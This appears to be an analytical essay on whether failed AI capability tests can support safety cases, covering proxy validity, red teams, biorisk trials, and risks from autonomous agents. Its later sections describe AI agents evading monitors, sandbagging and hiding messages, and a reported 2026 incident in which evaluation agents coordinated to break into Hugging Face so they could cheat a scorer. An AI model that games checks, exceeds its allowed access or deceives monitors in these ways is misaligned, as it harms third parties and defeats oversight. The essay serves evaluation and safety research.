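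Both ways of scoring shortcuts have drawbacks for an inability argument. Counting them as failures ignores paths that might exist outside the test, where an attacker need not follow the evaluators' rules. Counting them as successes assumes that the real target has similar weaknesses. Evaluators could instead report the shortcuts separately and assess which would work against the target in the risk model. In a cyber risk model, finding a hole in the test environment may be evidence of a relevant skill. For example, the models in OpenAI's July 2026 evaluation broke into Hugging Face for information that would help them cheat.

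The result does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out a dangerous task lasting 270 hours. METR concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. METR based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which is the kind of statistical forecast discussed in the previous section. METR also notes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ elsewhere. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

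### Listing the paths with experts

Evaluators can reduce the problem by asking experts to list every path they can think of, then testing at least one necessary step on each. Every path ruled out lowers b, the chance that a dangerous system does not need the skills under test. The method works best for harms that people have long experience with, such as fraud or password theft.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could in principle be enough for misuse by people, if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding ways to cause harm. They think that current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to bring out relevant abilities. If a developer publishes a model's weights, for example, attackers can study the model as thoroughly as the evaluators did.

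Experts who know how people attack may not anticipate what a model could suggest. Barnett and Thiergart give the hypothetical example of a language model that was also trained on genomic data and might identify biological threats that people miss. Even a list of every past method might therefore omit some that a new model could suggest.

Evaluators can roughly estimate how many paths they have missed by having two teams list paths separately. Ecologists use a similar calculation to estimate the size of an animal population. If each team lists 20 paths and 16 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25. Together the teams have listed 24 different paths, which suggests that one is missing. If only 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 40 and the teams have found 30.

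The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all paths are equally easy to think of. Experts with similar training will tend to think of the same paths and miss the same ones, which makes the estimate too low. The calculation can therefore show that a list is seriously incomplete, but not that it is complete. Goemans and colleagues call this uncertainty about whether an analysis covers everything "perhaps the core challenge" for safety cases about advanced AI.

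### Starting with the easiest risk models

Goemans and colleagues ask developers to test at least the easiest risk models, where the least sophisticated abilities would be enough to cause harm. They argue that a system that cannot enable even these scenarios is unlikely to be of high concern in others.

This argument could save evaluators a lot of work. If a model cannot help anyone break into a poorly defended company, evaluators can reasonably expect that it cannot help with the same attack on a well-defended one, because the harder attack involves all the difficulties of the easier one and more. They do not need to foresee every extra defence to draw this conclusion.

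The argument is much weaker when the harder scenario calls for different abilities, because people may then misjudge which risk models are more difficult for an AI system. An unanticipated path isn't in their ranking at all, and it could be easier than anything the evaluators tested. Testing the easiest known risk models is therefore a good way to cover harder versions of the same attacks, but it gives little assurance about attacks that work differently.

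### Tests that do not prescribe a strategy

Evaluators can also give the model a goal in a rich setting and let it choose its own approach. Duvenaud advocated this in October 2024, when he presented four new evaluations. They measure whether a model can lead a person to a bad decision, sabotage a code base, hide dangerous abilities during testing and undermine a system meant to detect bad behaviour. The team made the settings as rich as possible, for instance by using large code bases, so that evaluators would not have to decide in advance how a model would attack.

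Duvenaud criticises narrow tests because they can be trivial or impossible depending on how evaluators set them up. It may be very easy to mislead a novice who trusts the model and very hard to mislead an expert, and it is often unclear which of them resembles the victim of a real attack. In the newer tests, the model assists a person with a realistic goal, and in two of them an overseer also checks the model's work for anything suspicious. The team compared the overseer's suspicions with reactions to innocent but unhelpful actions, because people sometimes suspect harmless behaviour.

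In the decision test, the models led people to make worse decisions, but people also found these models somewhat more suspicious. Duvenaud's team used statistics from single interactions to simulate hundreds of thousands of interactions over a year of use, and worked backwards to possible thresholds. Duvenaud said the tests were still "toy" in an important sense and did not settle exactly where the thresholds should be. He also questioned whether they measured the hardest part of a real attack, which might be waiting for the right moment or behaving consistently over a long time.

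Failure in an open-ended test, unlike failure in a narrow one, suggests that the model could not find any path in the setting, including paths the evaluators had not noticed. But the test covers only the paths that exist in that setting. A large code base, for example, contains many places to hide a flaw but no employee who might reveal a password. Making the setting more realistic adds paths, but it also adds ways for the test to do real harm or for the model to cheat.

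#### What the EU Code asks for

European rules now include this kind of testing. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting describe the Code as voluntary and say they assumed that about 5 to 15 providers would be subject to these obligations.

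Companies that sign the Code agree to include open-ended testing in their evaluations, with the stated aim of understanding the risk better by looking for "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". They must also run evaluations suited to each risk, such as question sets, red-teaming and studies of human uplift, and model the pathways by which a risk could materialise.

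The requirement does not specify how much open-ended testing is enough or what a company may conclude if it finds nothing. Under the Code's general standards for evaluations, evaluators need adequate computing power, staff and access to the model, and at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most risks and methods. A company could meet these standards and still test the model in a setting that lacks the relevant path to the dangerous task.

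Open-ended testing is most useful if its findings change the other tests. METR's (2025) sample safety framework, which is based on the Code, includes open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviours and properties, and has a section on integrating the findings. For example, if a model unexpectedly gets into a test network by deceiving a simulated employee, the evaluators should add that path to the risk model and check whether their existing proxies still rule out the attack.

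### Watching for novel attacks after release

Goemans and colleagues recognise that developers cannot test for every attack before release, and they divide cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers understand conventional attacks well enough from past experience to list the main risk models and test them. Novel attacks are AI-enabled attacks that do not resemble known ones, and for these developers rely on monitoring after release. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that no release of a language model had yet led to a novel cyberattack and that it was speculative whether future systems would.

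They ask for three kinds of evidence about novel attacks. The developer must show that it monitors both the use of its model and wider threats, probably with help from specialist organisations and governments. It must also show that it has a procedure for revising the safety case when something new appears, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline quickly.

An alternative path to the dangerous task can be a conventional attack. Tricking an employee into giving up a password is one example, and flaw-finding exercises do not test for it. If the developer also leaves it off the list of conventional risk models, a monitoring team that looks only for novel attacks may miss it, even though the division into conventional and novel covers every attack in theory. Monitoring therefore has to cover conventional attacks that the tests did not rule out.

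Goemans and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. The first is that a novel attack could do harm faster than anyone can notice it and respond. A developer that needs a week to take a model offline may be able to limit a fraud that grows over several months, but not an attack that shuts down a water supply in an afternoon. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* also lists the potential to outpace mitigations and the difficulty of reversing harm among the characteristics that can contribute to a systemic risk.

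A developer that has published a model's weights cannot withdraw the model, and it may not be able to see how people use it. Monitoring can still warn potential victims and help them improve their defences.

The second objection is that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. Withdrawal would reduce revenue and disrupt customers, while the evidence of a new danger may still be uncertain. Goemans and colleagues say that a full safety case should explain how the developer would address both objections, but they do not provide that explanation themselves.

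The Code partly addresses the second. If a signatory finds that a model's risks are unacceptable, it must take whatever measures are necessary, which can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. It must also give independent evaluators free access to the most capable released versions and to the corresponding versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. These evaluators may find a dangerous path that the company would prefer to overlook. But the signatory still decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has written and justified in its safety framework.

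## Risks from people who misuse a model

Attackers can only use the paths to the dangerous task that they find, with or without the model's help. If nobody who wants to stop the water company's pumps would ever find a certain method, evaluators can safely overlook it. Barnett and Thiergart therefore consider proxy task validity potentially justifiable for misuse. Evaluators do not have to know every path to the dangerous task, but they must understand the threats as well as the attackers do, and their proxies must be necessary on every path those attackers could find.

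The same limit makes elicitation easier, because an attacker cannot use an ability that no person can draw out of the model. The developer can also give evaluators advantages that the public lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training and permission to train it further for the dangerous task, whereas the analyst in the infrastructure example has only an ordinary account. Evaluators keep these advantages over attackers only while the model's weights stay secure, and in 2024 Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that determined states could already steal the weights.

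Evaluators can be much better than attackers and still miss a path that the attackers find. Suppose there are 20 workable paths, the evaluators have a 95% chance of finding each one, and the attackers independently find each with probability a. The chance that the attackers find at least one path the evaluators missed is 1 − (1 − 0.05a)^20. The numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Attackers' chance of finding each path (a) | Chance that they find at least one path the evaluators missed |
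|---|---|
| 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 80% | 56% |

The true chance is probably lower for most attackers, because a path that experts overlook is usually hard for anyone to find. It could be higher for attackers who know something the evaluators do not. Attackers can also ask the model for ideas, so evaluators should do the same and add its suggestions to their list.

### A red team in place of the attackers

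Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a method in which the developer replaces the attackers with a red team that is at least as dangerous and measures what the red team can get out of the model. In one example, 100 full-time contractors stand in for lone terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists and are probably more skilled individually, so if they cannot get the model to do a task, the terrorists probably can't either. The developer must defend a comparison of labour and skill, which outsiders can check more easily than a claim about every path an attacker might take.

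However, the comparison concerns only elicitation, so it does not by itself make the proxy valid. If the contractors spend months on capture-the-flag exercises without success, terrorists would presumably fail them too, but might still get into a water company in a way the exercises do not cover. The contractors strengthen the case for proxy validity only if they also look for other paths and have backgrounds varied enough that they do not all miss the same ones.

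### Amateurs, states and published weights

The argument is strongest for amateurs with few resources, such as the analyst. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform these amateurs. But the number of attackers also matters. Redwood Research's example works partly because there are few lone terrorists. Online fraud attracts far more people than any developer could hire, and some of them will try things that a red team does not.

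A developer cannot show that its red team is at least as capable as a state. States have far more money and specialists, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that state capabilities are classified.

Barnett and Thiergart offer a different reason to worry less about states. If a model is not much better than human experts, a state may find it easier to use its own experts than to put great effort into eliciting the model's abilities. This would mean the model gives the state little uplift, but it would not make the proxy valid. The argument also does not hold if the model offers something new or makes an attack much cheaper. Even a model below human level could do this by automating an attack on a very large scale.

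Publishing a model's weights removes the evaluators' advantage in access and lets outsiders keep improving the model. Redwood Research doubts that any developer could assemble a substitute for the entire machine learning research community. A red team can still keep up with lone terrorists, because both can read the same published methods. The developer could therefore repeat the evaluation as methods improve, but once the weights are public, it can no longer withdraw a model that starts to pass.

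### Is laboratory skill a necessary step?

In biology, evaluators usually test models with written questions, but anyone making a biological weapon also has to work in a laboratory. Some of that work depends on tacit knowledge, which people cannot easily put into words. The main dispute is about the hands-on part of this knowledge, which people learn by doing. Sceptics argue that it is necessary and that text-based tests miss it.

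If the sceptics are right, a model that passes the written tests may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Failing those tests would still be good evidence of safety, because a novice needs good advice as well as manual skill. Evaluators could also use another proxy by testing whether novices with the model can learn the laboratory work. If they cannot, the model cannot get them through the whole task.

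That conclusion would not cover a trained biologist, or a novice with an accomplice who already has the skill.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biological risk evaluations. They consider poor scores on the usual question sets a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call high scores "highly ambiguous". The inference from poor scores is plausible for a chatbot, which can help a novice only through what it tells them, but it depends on the questions. In one common set, evaluators insert errors into published laboratory procedures and ask the model to find them. An attacker could look up the correct procedure, so a model that fails this test might still be useful to them.

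The text-based uplift trials that developers had published by mid-2025 did not test manual skill either. Ho and Berg also report the objection that virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed, but many people already have access to one. They think sceptics somewhat overstate the importance of hands-on knowledge, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it well above other obstacles.

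Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They also questioned three 2024 models about a dangerous virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

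The Norwegian case is relevant because a single success refutes a claim of impossibility. But it comes from chemistry, and keeping living cells healthy may be harder to learn alone. The conversations show that the models could give good instructions, which is consistent with the sceptics' view.

According to the published summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk by a member of the AI team at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the team validated AI-written procedures in real laboratories. This is stronger evidence than an expert's reading of the text. But if trained staff carried out the procedures, the validation does not show that a novice could.

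### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested novices directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants received safety training and a short course in using language models, but nobody taught them laboratory techniques.

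The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that together model the core of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 40.4% of participants would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it. Because so few succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

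For the core sequence, the corresponding estimate was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of novices succeeded without AI, this interval implies a success rate with AI of about 4.5% to 15.5%, so the models could have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate.

The partial results favoured AI more clearly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier and had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. With more time, more people in that group might have finished.

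#### What the trial adds to the dispute

Few novices in the trial completed the core sequence, which fits the sceptics' view that laboratory work is a serious obstacle. But more than half of those without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hands-on knowledge may be necessary, but novices can evidently learn some of it from videos.

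Some of the obstacles came from wrong information rather than a lack of manual skill. In a task on assembling DNA, the models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Better models could correct these errors without teaching anyone a physical skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer models specialised in biology make significantly fewer such errors.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied novices using models from the same period and found much greater uplift, but on tasks done at a computer.

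| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Questions and programming tasks on a computer | Physical laboratory |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | Up to 39 sessions of four hours |
| Result without AI | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core sequence |
| Result with AI | Over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core sequence |

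Novices were a little over three times as accurate with AI as without it. Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. The researchers leave open how the results would carry over to a laboratory.

The two studies give reason not to predict laboratory results from written ones, but they do not show that the written tests are invalid proxies in the sense of premise 1. The models helped with written tasks but did not clearly help people complete the laboratory work, as expected if good advice is necessary but not sufficient for success in the laboratory. A counterexample to premise 1 would be a model that did badly on the written tests and still gave novices substantial help in the laboratory.

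The study by Zhang and colleagues also shows that it is hard to find a good stand-in for an attacker. On a molecular biology test, the best model working alone scored 49.2%, while novices using AI averaged 25.3%. An evaluator who tested only novices would therefore underestimate what a more skilled user could get from the model. But on Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, so a model's own score is not a safe upper limit on what people can achieve with it. This result may be inflated, because a few participants found some of the questions online. Evaluators would do well to test both the model alone and people using it.

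#### Models that already pass the written tests

A developer whose model passes the written tests could try to replace them with a laboratory trial, arguing that novices who fail even with the model could not make a weapon. The trial by Hong and colleagues is a poor basis for this argument. It was easier than the real task in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into distinct tasks. But a real attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. Nine people in the trial also completed the core sequence, so the task was not beyond every novice.

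The result is also specific to models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

Finally, a trial that finds no significant difference may still have missed a real one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be a safety concern, giving a factor of five as an example, and then test whether the true effect is smaller. The intervals from the laboratory trial exclude an average uplift of that size, but not a doubling. Whether a doubling is acceptable depends on how many people would try and how much harm one success would do.

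### Strong scores without an explanation

Several models did well on biology tests in the spring of 2025. In June, critics complained that developers had reported these strong scores without explaining why they still concluded that the models were not too dangerous. OpenAI, for example, wrote that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. Its model o3 matched or beat human experts on several tests, but OpenAI did not explain why those results put the model below that threshold.

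A developer in this position is no longer relying on premise 1, because its model has not failed. It needs a different argument, for example that the tests are much easier than the real task. Hong and colleagues' later results give that argument some support. But the developer would also have to state what result would have changed its mind, or it could use the same argument to excuse any score.

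Ho and Berg found a threshold that may have been impossible to reach. In a trial of how well people could plan to acquire a biological weapon, Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so reaching the threshold would have required a score of 125%. If 100% was the maximum, no model could have raised scores more than fourfold, and a result below the threshold would be no evidence of safety. Ho and Berg could not tell whether it was, because Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores.

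Developers have some good reasons for saying little about their tests. Details could help an attacker, and training on published questions can spoil a test for later models. Ho and Berg partly accept the first reason, but note that developers also left out harmless details, such as the range of scores. They agree with Anthropic's decision to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not clearly rule out the risk.

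#### Comparing the reports with a standard

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three of the reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that they had helped to write. They chose the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed available. For eight of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion fully, and for another eight, at least one met it partly. No report met the remaining seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation or the specific results that would have changed its conclusion about the model's capabilities.

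The details of a comparison can matter a lot. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. One of these comparisons is uneven because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

The other example is a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. In OpenAI's version, the model had to choose one correct answer, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's designers recommend a version that requires all the correct answers, and on that version o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. Anyone who saw only the results from OpenAI's version might have concluded that the newer model was no better.

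Reed and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent reviewer, who can confirm publicly that the tests followed good practice. They accept that developers may reasonably judge the evidence as a whole instead of following fixed thresholds. A developer could still publish in advance the kinds of results that would indicate a higher risk, and revise the list later.

The study covers only three reports, all written before STREAM existed, and leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials. Reporting may have improved since. But a reader cannot tell whether a score rules out a danger unless the developer has stated which scores would not rule it out.

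### Validating a proxy by task similarity

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes checking proxies with data, using the task similarity index mentioned earlier. Experts would rate each task on 18 dimensions, such as its complexity, the biology knowledge and tools it requires, and how easily others could detect the activity. A formula would combine the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score, S. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to see whether proxies predict their targets better when S is high.

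In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a procedure for making a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The similarity is 0.78. The chance that the proxy is valid, meaning that its results correlate well enough with those for the target, is then:

P(valid) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 × 0.78)) ≈ 0.88

The ratings and constants are assumptions for illustration. With these constants, a pair of tasks with a similarity of 0 would still have a 68% chance of being valid, and a similarity of 1 would raise that only to 91%. Researchers would need real measurements to find out whether similarity makes more difference than this.

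The paper also gives two different standards for how strong the prediction must be. The out-of-sample R² of 0.25 mentioned earlier corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, but the threshold in the appendix is a correlation of only 0.25, or an R² of about 0.06.

As with the benchmark correlations, neither standard shows that the proxy is necessary. Suppose uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target are both normally distributed, and a result on the proxy is one standard deviation below average. Uplift on the target still has a 28% chance of being above average if the correlation is 0.5, and a 40% chance if it is 0.25.

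A higher correlation would reduce these errors, but the similarity score would still be symmetric, so it can't show whether the proxy is necessary for the target or the target for the proxy. Two tasks can be very similar when the proxy is slightly easier than the target, which is what evaluators want, or when it is slightly harder, in which case a dangerous model might fail the proxy.

The worked example has a mild form of this problem. Excluding the four dimensions that describe risk, the proxy is rated the same as or lower than the target on 12 of the remaining 14. It is rated slightly higher on the other two, programming and social engineering (manipulating people). This breaks the rule that a proxy must demand no more than the dangerous task on any dimension, and the violation is not apparent from the similarity score of 0.78.

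Researchers could adapt the method to test more directly whether uplift on the proxy is necessary for uplift on the target. Using pairs in which both tasks are safe, they could count how often a model gives people substantial uplift on the target but none on the proxy. This would measure the kind of error that lets a dangerous model through, though researchers would still have to assume that the dangerous task behaves like the safe ones.

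## Risks from systems that act on their own

Evaluators who assess misuse only have to anticipate what human attackers could do. But a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, might cause harm with no attacker involved.

Suppose the water company lets an AI agent maintain its software, and the agent itself stops the pumps. An outsider would first have to break into the network, but the agent already has a login. The agent could fail every test of finding security flaws and still be able to shut off the pumps.

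Barnett and Thiergart write that it is not clear how anyone could justify proxy task validity for risks of this kind. They object that a developer has to give reasons for the assumption, and that the reasons available for misuse depend on facts about people. They do not claim that the assumption is false for every autonomous system.

### What changes without a human attacker

When a system acts on its own, there is no human attacker whose abilities evaluators can try to match. Barnett and Thiergart say evaluators must instead get close to the "true limit" of the system's capabilities, because a misaligned system might use its abilities far better than evaluators can elicit them. A developer can compare a red team with a group of terrorists by size and skill, but it has no similar way to compare a red team with the limit of a model's abilities, because it knows that limit only from what someone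 has already elicited.

The system may also use paths that people would not. Barnett and Thiergart worry that it could exploit a threat "in inhuman ways" that do not require competence at the proxy tasks. Suppose that, besides the 20 paths in the earlier calculation, there are five that no person would think of, and the system has a 30% chance of finding each one independently. It then has a 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, chance of finding at least one of the five, however thoroughly evaluators searched for the other 20. These numbers are invented, and a given task may have no such paths. But evaluators could not estimate how many there are by comparing the lists of two human teams, since neither list would include any of them.

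Evaluators also rely on correlations between human abilities. Barnett and Thiergart warn that AI systems may have a radically different mix of abilities, and the uneven results on easy and hard tasks support this. A low score on one skill may then be weak evidence about a related skill that nobody tested.

Finally, a system may find a harmful use for an ability that evaluators measured correctly but thought harmless. The maintenance agent's evaluators might know that it writes clear reports, but not consider that a false report could lead an engineer to switch off the pumps. This is a gap in the threat model rather than a fault in a proxy. Such gaps are harder to close here than for misuse because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, the list of threats must include those that only the AI system would notice.

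The lack of a human standard is a problem for every autonomous system, because no attacker is involved. The other three problems depend on how much the system differs from people, which researchers can partly investigate.

Tests for these risks also need to happen earlier. A developer can prevent most misuse by not releasing a dangerous model, but Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model could do serious harm during training or internal use, before any pre-release tests.

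### Breadth, repetition and copies

Current AI systems differ from people in how much they know, how often they can try something and how many copies of them can work at once. Each difference can let a system complete a dangerous task in a way that a human attacker could not.

In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, an AI agent with unusually broad knowledge wants to persuade an AI monitor that it is in a real situation and not in a test. The agent may recognize from the writing style and content who is behind an anonymous Twitter account, which a human tester in a hurry would be unlikely to work out. It could use such knowledge to convince the monitor, even if it was worse than people at most other tasks. A test of its general ability to persuade people would not measure this ability.

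Repetition can replace skill. A padlock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, and someone who cannot pick locks can still open it by trying them all, which takes less than 14 hours at five seconds each. Few people would have the patience, but a machine can keep trying for that long. A lock-picking test would therefore be a poor proxy for whether a machine could open the padlock.

There is some evidence that AI agents work by trying many solutions and keeping the best. RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research tasks on which METR compared AI agents with human experts. Participants can run a scoring function to see how good their current solution is, and according to Redwood Research, the agents ran it about eight times as often as the experts did. A person who needs an hour to try an idea will choose ideas carefully, while an agent that can produce a new version within minutes can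 try many.

The figure describes the agents' behaviour and doesn't prove that frequent scoring caused their results. It also comes from tasks with quick and accurate feedback, which a real target rarely provides. A defender may notice repeated failures and shut the agent out. Still, this setting has no obvious limit on attempts. The analyst in the infrastructure example could make about 100, whereas an autonomous system could make as many as its computing power allows, and evaluators may not know how much it will have.

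#### Why copies that share results are different

Many copies of a system can build on each other's successes instead of each attempting the whole task alone. Suppose a task has four steps, and an agent has the same small chance of success at each. In the third column of the table, 700 agents each try all four steps alone. In the last column, 175 agents work on each step, and one success at a step lets the whole group move on.

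| Chance of success per step | One agent completes all four steps | At least one of 700 separate agents does | 700 agents sharing results do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000001% | 0.0007% | 47% |
| 5% | 0.0006% | 0.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 0.01% | 6.8% | over 99.9% |

The numbers are illustrative. They assume that the attempts are independent, which is optimistic because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The results must also be something one agent can hand to another, such as a password or a finished program. Adding copies doesn't help if the model has no chance of completing some step.

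Even so, the table shows why testing one agent may tell evaluators little about a group. "If a system can do D, it can do P" may be true when a single agent does both tasks, but false when a group does D and evaluators test only one member on P. Testing a small group would not solve this. If each agent had a 1% chance of completing its step, twelve agents sharing results, with three on each of four steps, would complete the task less than once in a million runs.

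### Why human demonstrations may not be enough

Training a model on human solutions to the proxy tasks works poorly if the model's best method is one that people do not use. On a research task, for example, an expert might think for long periods and call the scoring function only a few times. A model that learned to imitate the expert might do worse than one that kept testing new versions. Redwood Research warns more generally that a model may do much better with a strategy suited to its own strengths than by copying people.

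*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example from physics. A model might solve hard problems either by deriving an exact answer or by writing a simulation that closely approximates it. If the training examples contain only derivations, the model will become much less likely to try a simulation. If it was better at simulations, the training will have hidden some of its ability.

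For some abilities, there are no suitable demonstrations to train a model on. Barnett and Thiergart accept that training on demonstrations might work for known kinds of software flaw, but nobody can demonstrate how to find a kind that people have not yet discovered. The lack of demonstrations also weakens the main defence against sandbagging, which uses the same sort of training.

People can partly make up for a model's greater skill by taking more time. Redwood Research notes that a person can spend a week constructing an action that an AI agent generates in five minutes, so demonstrations may remain useful until models are far better than people. Reinforcement learning can also find strategies that nobody demonstrated.

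A search for ways a model could do a task may miss the ones it is best at, which would make the model look less capable than it is. Redwood Research gives the example of steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text or other data. There are very many ways to do this, and a model may be much better at some than at others. People may not be able to guess which.

A developer who has used only human demonstrations has mostly tested whether the model can do the proxy task the way a human would. That may be close to what matters when the threat is a human attacker with the same training methods. When the threat is an autonomous system, evaluators should also train the model with reinforcement learning and check whether its successful attempts use methods that their experts did not suggest.

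### Judging machines by a human standard

Treating human methods as the norm can affect how researchers interpret a failure. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish a system's performance, how closely its behaviour meets a standard of success, from its competence, its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Researchers often doubt that a language model's good performance shows competence, but Millière and Rathkopf observe that researchers are much less likely to doubt that poor performance shows incompetence.

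The bias called "auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a failure always means the system lacks the ability being tested. It overlooks auxiliary factors, which are other causes of the failure. For example, Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". They also measured directly which sentence the models rated as more probable. The direct measure gave different and often better results, because the models did not have to make an explicit judgement about grammar.

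Unequal conditions can cause the same mistake. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with several nested clauses. Lampinen noticed that only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When he gave the models a few examples, they did as well as people or better.

These are mostly cases of weak elicitation. But a proxy's validity can also depend on whether a demand is auxiliary, as in a dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues found that models could match or beat the average person at puzzles such as completing a pattern of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then rearranged the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which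 the models did badly without a tool for running code.

When a safety test of analogies also requires counting, the relevance of a failure depends on the dangerous task. If the task also requires counting and the system would have no tool for it, the failure is relevant. If the task requires analogies but no counting, a dangerous system could fail the test only because it cannot count.

The other bias is "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a system lacks real competence if it solves a problem differently from people. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a model that has learned to add by a general method unlike the human one. Someone might similarly say that an agent that succeeds through constant trial and error lacks real research ability. That may be a fair criticism in a debate about intelligence, but an attack on a water company would do the same harm whichever method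 the attacker used.

Millière and Rathkopf discuss cognition in general and do not study dangerous tasks. Their examples give evaluators reasons to question what a failure shows, but they do not estimate how often a failed safety test is misleading.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, models in an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The incident is the best-documented case so far of many AI agents working together in a way nobody had planned. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it, and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

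OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible because of mistakes in the evaluation, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concludes that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

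According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from an internal research model of comparable scale. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards so that the evaluation would show what the models could do.

#### What tests of single agents would have missed

METR judges that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing but gave the others useful information. A lone agent would have gained nothing from this. The agents also divided the work. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

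A test of one agent could have measured how well it found flaws, but not how well it organised others or used their results. OpenAI says in its technical report that defenders should no longer assume that the limits of individual human attackers' attention and coordination constrain a sophisticated attack. It adds that agents can combine weaknesses into attack paths that are not apparent when people assess each weakness separately. Evaluators who test each skill separately can likewise miss what an agent can do by combining its skills.

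METR acknowledges several limits to the evidence for a group advantage. Without further experiments, it is hard to know how difficult the milestones were. The agents sometimes got into conflicts, and METR could not tell how much coordination helped them and how much it distracted them. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. METR's list of group milestones covers the agents' attempts to deceive the scorer and the tools they built along the way. It does not include the break-in itself, so it is not evidence that a single agent could not have broken into Hugging Face.

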